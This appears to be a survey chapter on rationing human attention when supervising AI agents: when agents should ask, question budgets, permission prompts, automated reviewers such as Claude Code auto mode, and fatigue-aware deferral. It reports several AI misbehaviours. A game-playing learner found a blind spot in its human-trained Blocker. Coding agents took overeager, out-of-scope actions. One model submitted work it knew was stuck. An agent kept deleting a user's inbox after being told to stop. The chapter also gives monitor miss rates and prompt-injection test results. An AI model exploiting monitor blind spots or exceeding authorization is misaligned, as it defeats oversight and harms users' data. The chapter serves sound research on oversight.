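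A ratio of vehicles to assistants, like the fan-out formula, describes average demand, but shared causes make peak demand far higher. In learning fleets, the policy itself is another shared cause. If a new version handles rain badly, every robot caught in the rain may need help at the same time.

A company could keep enough staff for the worst hour, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It could also make it safe for vehicles to wait for help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway, but a taxi in the middle of an intersection has fewer options.

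Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. The company can now tell every car in an area that a blackout is why the lights are dark, so one person's decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and no longer suited the size of its fleet. With fewer questions, cars also cross more dark intersections without a human check, so the change is safe only if they can handle those intersections well enough on their own.

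Neither measure helps a car that physically can't move. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of battery power during holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Advice can't restart a car with an empty battery, so the number of people who can reach stranded vehicles also limits fleet size.

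## Rationing the questions an AI agent asks

Waymo reduced its assistants' work by having its cars ask fewer questions. Deciding when to ask is also a problem for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task with tools such as a search engine or a company's order records. Users rarely state everything an agent needs to know. For example, a customer may ask to exchange shoes without giving a size. The agent can ask the customer, look for the answer in past orders, or guess. Asking takes the customer's time, searching may fail, and a wrong guess can ruin the task.

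### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an answer is expected to improve the result. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on decision theory, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. They subtract a cost, c, for the user's effort:

net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − c

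The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose an agent is booking a flight and is 70% confident that the user wants the morning one. The right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Booking the morning flight now is worth 7 on average, and booking after asking is worth 10, so the answer is worth 3. If asking a question subtracts 1 from the value, the agent should ask. At 95% confidence, the answer is worth only 0.5, so the agent should book without asking. It should also do so at 70% confidence if the right flight is worth only 1, because the answer is then worth 0.3. A trigger based only on confidence, such as KnowNo's conformal shortlist, can't distinguish this last case from the first.

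An agent gains nothing by asking a question whose answer wouldn't change its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a candy blend using an outdated price for glucose syrup. The old price makes the expected profit $450 too high, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent has no reason to ask for the current one.

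In practice, the language model has to estimate all these quantities. In the method of Dong and colleagues, it assigns probabilities to what the user might want, predicts the possible answers to each question and updates the probabilities after each answer. They tested this on guessing games in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. When each question lost the agent 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01 with one model, and the best alternative they had tuned scored 3.65. When each question lost it 0.20 points, the method scored −0.96. An agent that asked nothing would have scored 0, so the method still asked questions that weren't worth the deduction. It also deducts the same amount for every question, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge simplifies how people experience effort.

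### Searching before asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) adds the option of searching. In its mathematical model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, getting an answer, searching and waiting.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with a probability of 30%. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. In an example where a search costs 0.1, an answer and each period of delay cost 1, and the person is available half the time, the best moment to ask depends on the cost of notifying them:

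| Cost of notifying the person | When to ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | Immediately |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

After asking, the agent should keep searching for a while and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra unit of work, even though it follows the optimal plan in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

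When several questions are waiting, the best order depends on all of them. With two questions waiting, it may be best for the person to answer the urgent one first, even if a search will probably settle it. That can change if a third question needs a human answer. In simulations, a rule that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know all the probabilities and that the person always answers correctly, and nobody has tested the rule with real users.

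### A budget and a price

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an agent asks from how well it asks. An interruption budget limits the number of discretionary questions per task, which include clarifications, optional confirmations and suggestions that need a response. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, are exempt. Once the budget is used up, the system refuses further questions and tells the agent to proceed with what it knows.

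To measure how well the agent asks, they define a user-attention cost:

cost of one question = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

Another language model, the judge, scores each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. A question is valuable if the task requires the answer, the user can provide it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. The judge receives the conversation up to the question, but not the reply or the outcome. Each question incurs a deduction of between 1 and 3 units.

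If a customer's shoes are out of stock, a short message asking whether a black pair would do might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, so it counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. A rambling message asking the customer to confirm the number of their only order might score 10 and 2, so it counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 units. A simple count of messages would treat the two as equal.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 tasks from four customer-service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Each model attempted every task three times under each rule. Another language model played the customer, starting with a vague request and giving details only when asked. The table shows averages over all models and domains. Reward is the benchmark's task score out of 100.

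| Rule for asking | Questions per task | Attention cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 35.4 |
| At most one | 0.84 | 1.19 | 42.3 |
| At most two | 1.45 | 2.13 | 45.4 |
| At most three | 1.90 | 2.84 | 46.6 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 2.43 | 3.73 | 47.0 |
| Value-of-information rule | 2.91 | 4.61 | 47.4 |
| No limit | 2.84 | 4.42 | 49.4 |

Budgets of one, two and three questions cut the demand on human attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, and kept 86%, 92% and 94% of the reward. The reward figures make the budgets look more effective than they were, because agents that asked nothing already earned 72% of the reward. Of the reward that came from asking, the budgets kept 49%, 71% and 80%.

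Extra questions brought diminishing returns. Agents with a budget of one question earned 5.8 points of reward per unit of attention. Without a limit, the questions agents asked beyond a budget of three earned only 1.8 points per unit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user and the task. Telling agents to ask sparingly worked less well than a firm limit of three questions, because it lost nearly as much reward but saved less than half as much attention.

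The value-of-information rule did poorly, but this version wasn't a full test of the idea. It valued a question by how much more certain the agent expected to become about what the user wanted, and ignored how much the answer would improve the result. Accounting for that improvement is the main reason to use value of information.

The savings look smaller for the customer once exempt requests are included. Under a budget, agents still sent about 3.7 exempt requests per task, which was more than the number of discretionary requests. Counting each exempt request as one unit too reduces the savings to 38%, 27% and 17%. Agents also combined questions, and with a budget of one, 64% of their messages contained more than one question. Counting each question separately still gives savings of 68%, 47% and 32%, so agents didn't simply ask the same questions in fewer messages.

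The right question budget depends on the model and the task. With no limit in telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single message was nearly enough in online shopping, where it could cover size, colour and price together, but in the other three domains it kept only 20–35% of the gain from asking. In a test on research questions, where the user held up to 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by just 16% and lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6.

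### Checking a question against memory

A budget doesn't determine which questions the agent asks. For that, Zhang and colleagues add memory-guided review:

1. The agent drafts a question.
2. The same language model reviews the draft in a separate step. It sees recent messages, the remaining budget and a memory of the session.
3. It approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the answer is already in memory or available through a tool.
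4. The system delivers an approved or replacement question and deducts it from the budget.

The memory holds a word-for-word record of everything the user has written, which the model can't edit. It also holds a summary that the model updates, with links to the evidence for each entry. This keeps the user's wishes separate from facts the agent has found. For example, a larger size being in stock doesn't mean the customer wants it.

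With the same budgets, memory-guided review cut attention use by a further 13% on average, from 2.06 to 1.80 units, and lowered the reward from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in reward between memory-guided review and budgets that used the same amount of attention. The review adds about eight seconds of computing time per task.

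Review without memory also saved attention, but it removed good and bad questions alike. For the same amount of attention, it scored 0.7 points lower than a plain budget. That difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 0.9-point advantage of review with memory over review without it is. The reviewer without memory couldn't see answers that had dropped out of the recent messages. When GPT-6 Astra handled telecoms tasks, repeated questions about the customer's phone line made up 36% of cases without memory, 18% when the reviewer saw more of the recent conversation, and 1% with memory.

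Even with memory, the reviewer in online shopping mistook the options on a product page for the customer's preferences. It blocked questions about waist size, for instance, because the page listed the available sizes. Agents with memory-guided review learned 22.6% of the customers' unstated requirements, compared with 28.3% under a plain budget. Their questions still received good scores, because the judge scores only the questions an agent asks. When the reviewer had to give specific grounds for blocking a question, the reward rose by 5.2 points with three of the models. The same change seemed to worsen results in retail during development, so it isn't a general fix.

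### Do people agree with the cost?

Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each. In half the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions but different attention costs. In those pairs, leaving out ties, the annotators chose the conversation with the higher attention cost 75% of the time (95% interval, 65% to 85%). Counting questions can't distinguish the conversations in these pairs, so the surcharges measure something that people notice.

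Nearly all of this came from the value score, which alone matched the annotators 74% of the time. Reading effort alone matched them 57% of the time, which could be chance, but the paired conversations differed little in reading effort. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with a clear difference in burden, so agreement would probably be lower for typical pairs.

The annotators judged finished transcripts, and none had to stop other work to answer an agent. The cost is also the same for the first question of the morning and the fiftieth of the afternoon. A user who ran thirty tasks a day under the three-question budget would get 57 discretionary questions and about 110 exempt ones. Nobody has measured how well people would answer by the end of the day, or whether they would start to agree with whatever the agent suggested.

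Another weakness is that the result depends on the instructions given to the simulated customers. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one, memory-guided review raised the reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't know which version is more realistic.

### When the unasked question mattered

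An average reward also doesn't show how much harm a missing answer does. Tang and colleagues measure this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The user knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, for example that one van must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. For each fact, software computes how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent doesn't learn it. Many important facts have an unimportant look-alike, such as another van's return time, which doesn't affect the best plan.

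Four recent models wrote first plans that were impossible to carry out 5–28% of the time when they had all the facts, and 58–98% of the time when they had to ask for them. Three of the models learned 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the unimportant ones that looked similar, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask. The fourth hardly asked anything. Asking more questions wasn't enough on the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 per task but learned no larger a share of the important facts than of the similar-looking ones.

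Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent that guesses and relies on later correction will therefore get less help from real people than simulations suggest. Even so, the share of impossible plans fell from 33% to 8% after revisions. But the participants could see a check of each plan against the true facts. Without that check, a busy supervisor might approve a bad plan, and some actions, such as cancelling a booking, leave no chance to revise.

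### Training agents to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn when to ask. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent usually discovers a gap only after starting work, and it can't finish correctly without asking. Models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had every detail, but 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a gap and wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

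Their score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

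Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning. It earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and succeeded more often on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa, which suggests the model had learned something general about when to ask.

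Even without counting the final reward, these rewards make a question worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold allows many irrelevant questions, which would take up a real user's time. The "user" here was a program that returned either the missing detail or a fixed reply that the question was irrelevant. Training can also leave agents asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with simulated users improved models' results by about 50 points when the number of questions was fixed. When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early and missed information the user could have given.

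## Permission requests and automated reviewers

An agent makes a permission request when it has already chosen an action and needs its supervisor only to approve or block it, whereas it asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks. Many agents that write software stop for approval before running a command or changing a file, which can interrupt the supervisor dozens or hundreds of times a day. To reduce these interruptions, developers have started to use automated reviewers, programs that approve or block actions in the supervisor's place.

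### Learning what a person would block

The idea is older than today's agents. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a program to learn three Atari video games without ever causing a "catastrophe", an outcome they had declared unacceptable from the start. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Their method has three steps:

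1. For four and a half hours, the game runs slowly while a person watches every frame. The person blocks any action that is about to cause a catastrophe, and the program carries out a safe action instead and receives a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, and accept false alarms in return.
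3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the program learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game when it had no oversight. In Road Runner, deaths continued, but the Blocker cut the rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed completely. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect an imminent death. A learner that gains from a forbidden action in effect searches for cases the reviewer misses. Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting a few human labelling errors, and retrained the Blocker,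 which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

In another experiment, the program was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. It learned to avoid most of them but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, this was because a program that rarely experiences a catastrophe gradually forgets how bad it is. The Blocker therefore has to keep running permanently.

The main obstacle was the human time needed to train the Blocker:

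human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The safer a learner is, the longer a person must watch it to collect enough catastrophes to train its automated reviewer. In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the beginning, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year.

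Reviewers built on language models avoid most of this burden because they can follow written rules about what to block without first seeing a hundred examples of disasters. By 2026, such reviewers had begun to replace people in approving programming agents' commands, one of the most common forms of supervision.

### What people do with permission requests

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before most such actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

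The contrast shows that people don't accept everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't prove that they approve commands without reading them. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it includes choices they have opinions about, so a rejection may just mean "do it differently". Most commands are routine, and if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would reject even fewer than 3%.

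Other evidence points more clearly to inattention. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. A prompt typically shows the command but not its effect on the user's files, and a short command can run a long script that the user never sees.

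Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Most respondents said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, who if anything probably understated their carelessness.

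*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust. Any system that learns from approvals would treat such approvals as considered preferences.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention directly, one has to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional software testers, whom it paid through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier behind its automated reviewer, called auto mode. (A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs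 into categories, here "allow" and "block".)

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

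People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while still interrupting people for every request.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles both the vigilance decrement and the effect of frequent false alarms, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. But this decline accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

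The detection rate for real developers may differ from 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose. Someone who has spent months on a database is more likely to notice a command that would delete it. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful or made them hurry to finish the coding.

The fall from 17% to 5% is even less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized session lengths or the position of the planted command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so part of the fall could be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

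The comparison also omits how often reviewers block safe commands. A program that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the classifier in these sessions. The company was also evaluating its own product shortly before making it the default. Still, the gap is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

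A second comparison, from real use, is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a language model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. If manually approved sessions were flagged only 38% as often as auto mode sessions, such harm would have been equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work.

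Outside organisations have tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions to the agent. None of these attacks succeeded. This was mostly due to the models' own resistance, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even with every permission check switched off.

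### How the automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review in detail. An action passes through up to three stages:

1. Some actions are exempt. They include reading and searching files, edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Very broad rules, such as permission to run any script, don't count in this mode.
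2. A language model checks every other action with a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Its decision is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command, and keeps out hostile text from web pages. But without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine what a command refers to. For example, if the agent cancels "job 123", the classifier can't check whose job it is.

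When the system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The system stops the agent and returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running inside an automated process with nobody to ask, the run ends instead.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the filter performed alone and how the two checks performed together. The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The 52 dangerous ones were real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to be helpful but went beyond what the user wanted.

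| | Harmless actions stopped | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Per 1,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would stop 85, and the complete system stops four. Slower reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also removes some correct ones, so the miss rate more than doubles, to 17%. Because that figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% by a standard calculation.

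Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the complete system would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so more than 80% of its alarms would be false. But the agent handles the false alarms itself, usually by trying another route, so they don't wear down a person's attention. At four false alarms per 1,000 harmless actions, the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because an agent that has been blocked tends to try something similar.

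In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some work is not consent to overwrite its history. The company tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Anthropic wrote at the time that the system was meant for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and that for someone who reviews every action carefully it was "arguably a regression". Five months later the company announced auto mode as the default for most individual and team subscribers, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in it on every plan by November. The main change was in the evidence about how well people review commands. If the typical user stops one dangerous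 command in seven, a classifier that stops five in six is a large improvement. The minority who read every command may be worse off if they accept the default, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for important changes to live systems.

### When the user never said what was allowed

The miss rate depends heavily on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests that made clear what the user wanted done but not exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% interval, 74% to 87%). Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test concentrates on hard cases that make up an unknown share of ordinary work.

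Seven months later, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' automated reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. None of the reviewers was clearly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

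Most of these errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without mentioning that a colleague's files are off limits. Even a careful reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been told, and using a stronger model didn't reliably help.

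Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state what the agent could change, such as files belonging to a certain person and project in a certain environment. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
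| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, whereas moving a threshold only trades one for the other. (The "before" figures differ slightly from the first run because the reviewers are inconsistent. Claude Code's approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.)

The sentence helped the agents even more than it helped their reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with it, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Writing one sentence at the start takes a supervisor much less time than giving a hundred approvals, and on these tasks it prevented more harm than any reviewer did.

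However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so these always contained the relevant rule. Real users would have to think of that rule themselves, before they knew what the agent would try.

### Rules that people write in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

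One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model approved the actions it classified as safe and sent the others to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
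|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Writing rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably save time in such a short session, and gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

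It is unclear why the rule-writers approved more than the other groups, though having set rules may have made them feel protected already. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later. After correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the group that approved everything was statistically reliable. Not everyone would share the study's definition of overreach, either. It included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked the assistant to do but few people would mind, and nearly all participants allowed it.

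In the second group, the model sent the participants all seven overreach actions and only three harmless ones, so 70% of its alarms were justified. The participants still approved almost half of the overreach actions. A reviewer that refers suspect actions to a person can stop only those the person rejects. Claude Code's reviewer avoids this limit because it blocks actions itself, but its mistakes stand unless someone notices them.

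Participants did far better than the software testers, who stopped 13.6% of the commands planted among their requests. The comparison is rough because the tasks, the people and the seriousness of the actions all differ. But the participants' 18 requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal, which should make it much easier to stay alert.

### Predicting which data a person would share

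A system can infer people's rules from their earlier decisions instead of asking for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to "train" an imaginary personal assistant. Each person saw 20 situations in areas such as health, travel and finance. They decided whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool and whether it should do the same in future without asking. In a quarter of the situations, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't require.

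People gave permanent permission to share data in 56% of decisions about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Within one area, the same person tended to decide the same way, and different people showed similar patterns. Wu and colleagues used both regularities in a predictor that gives a language model the person's earlier decisions as examples and combines the model's answer with the choices of similar people.

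The predictor matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. When it decided only the requests it was confident about and left the rest to the person, it matched them 94.4% of the time. With no history for a person, it matched 66.9% of their decisions, and examples from one to four earlier tasks improved this by 10.8%. A new user would therefore have to answer only a few requests before the predictor became noticeably better.

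These figures measure agreement with what people chose, and people often chose badly. Sharing too much was considerably more common than sharing too little, and nobody in the study gave the appropriate answer every time. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A predictor that copied such decisions perfectly would also share too much, without giving anyone a chance to reconsider. Saunders and colleagues could repair their Blocker by correcting its training labels because everyone agreed on what a death in Road Runner looked like, but with personal data it is harder to tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

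The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants made them after answering privacy questions meant to make them more careful, so they may be more careless with a real assistant. An accuracy of 94.4% still leaves about one wrong decision in 18, which could be acceptable for music preferences but is more serious for a passport number, which can't be taken back once shared.

### Approving less and interrupting more

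People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions' experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%.

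Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, rather than giving up oversight. Beginners check each action before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In robotics terms, users move from system-gated supervision, with a trigger that fires at nearly every step, to human-gated supervision.

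Less favorable explanations could also fit the figures. Beginners can refuse an action they dislike, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Like any count of interventions, this one omits problems that nobody noticed.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). This supervision is useful because it keeps the work on course, but it is a different task from catching the rare command that would destroy something.

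On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A person can easily watch a whole turn when it is short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch scrolling commands for that long, and the attention of those who do declines, as it does for anyone who monitors automation.

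Even someone who is paying attention may not be able to interrupt an agent in time. A poor approach to a programming problem develops over minutes, which leaves time to step in, but a destructive command can finish in less than a second. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

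## Adjusting the work to a supervisor who tires

In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, while the classifier's detection rate stayed the same. A system could leave more decisions to the classifier as the person tires, let the person rest, or change what they are doing.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a way of dividing decisions between a trained model and a person. A gate, usually another neural network, examines each case, such as a medical image, and sends it to one or the other. It learns from examples with known answers, by minimising:

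expected errors = average of [g × (1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0)]

Here g is the probability that the gate gives the case to the model. Most triggers are based only on whether the model is likely to fail, but the gate's decision also depends on whether the person would do any better.

Most gates assume that the person is as accurate at the end of a session as at the start. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. Their method, FALCON, keeps a counter, n, that goes up by one whenever the person handles a case and stays the same when the model does. The person's accuracy depends on n. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

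warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n_peak)²

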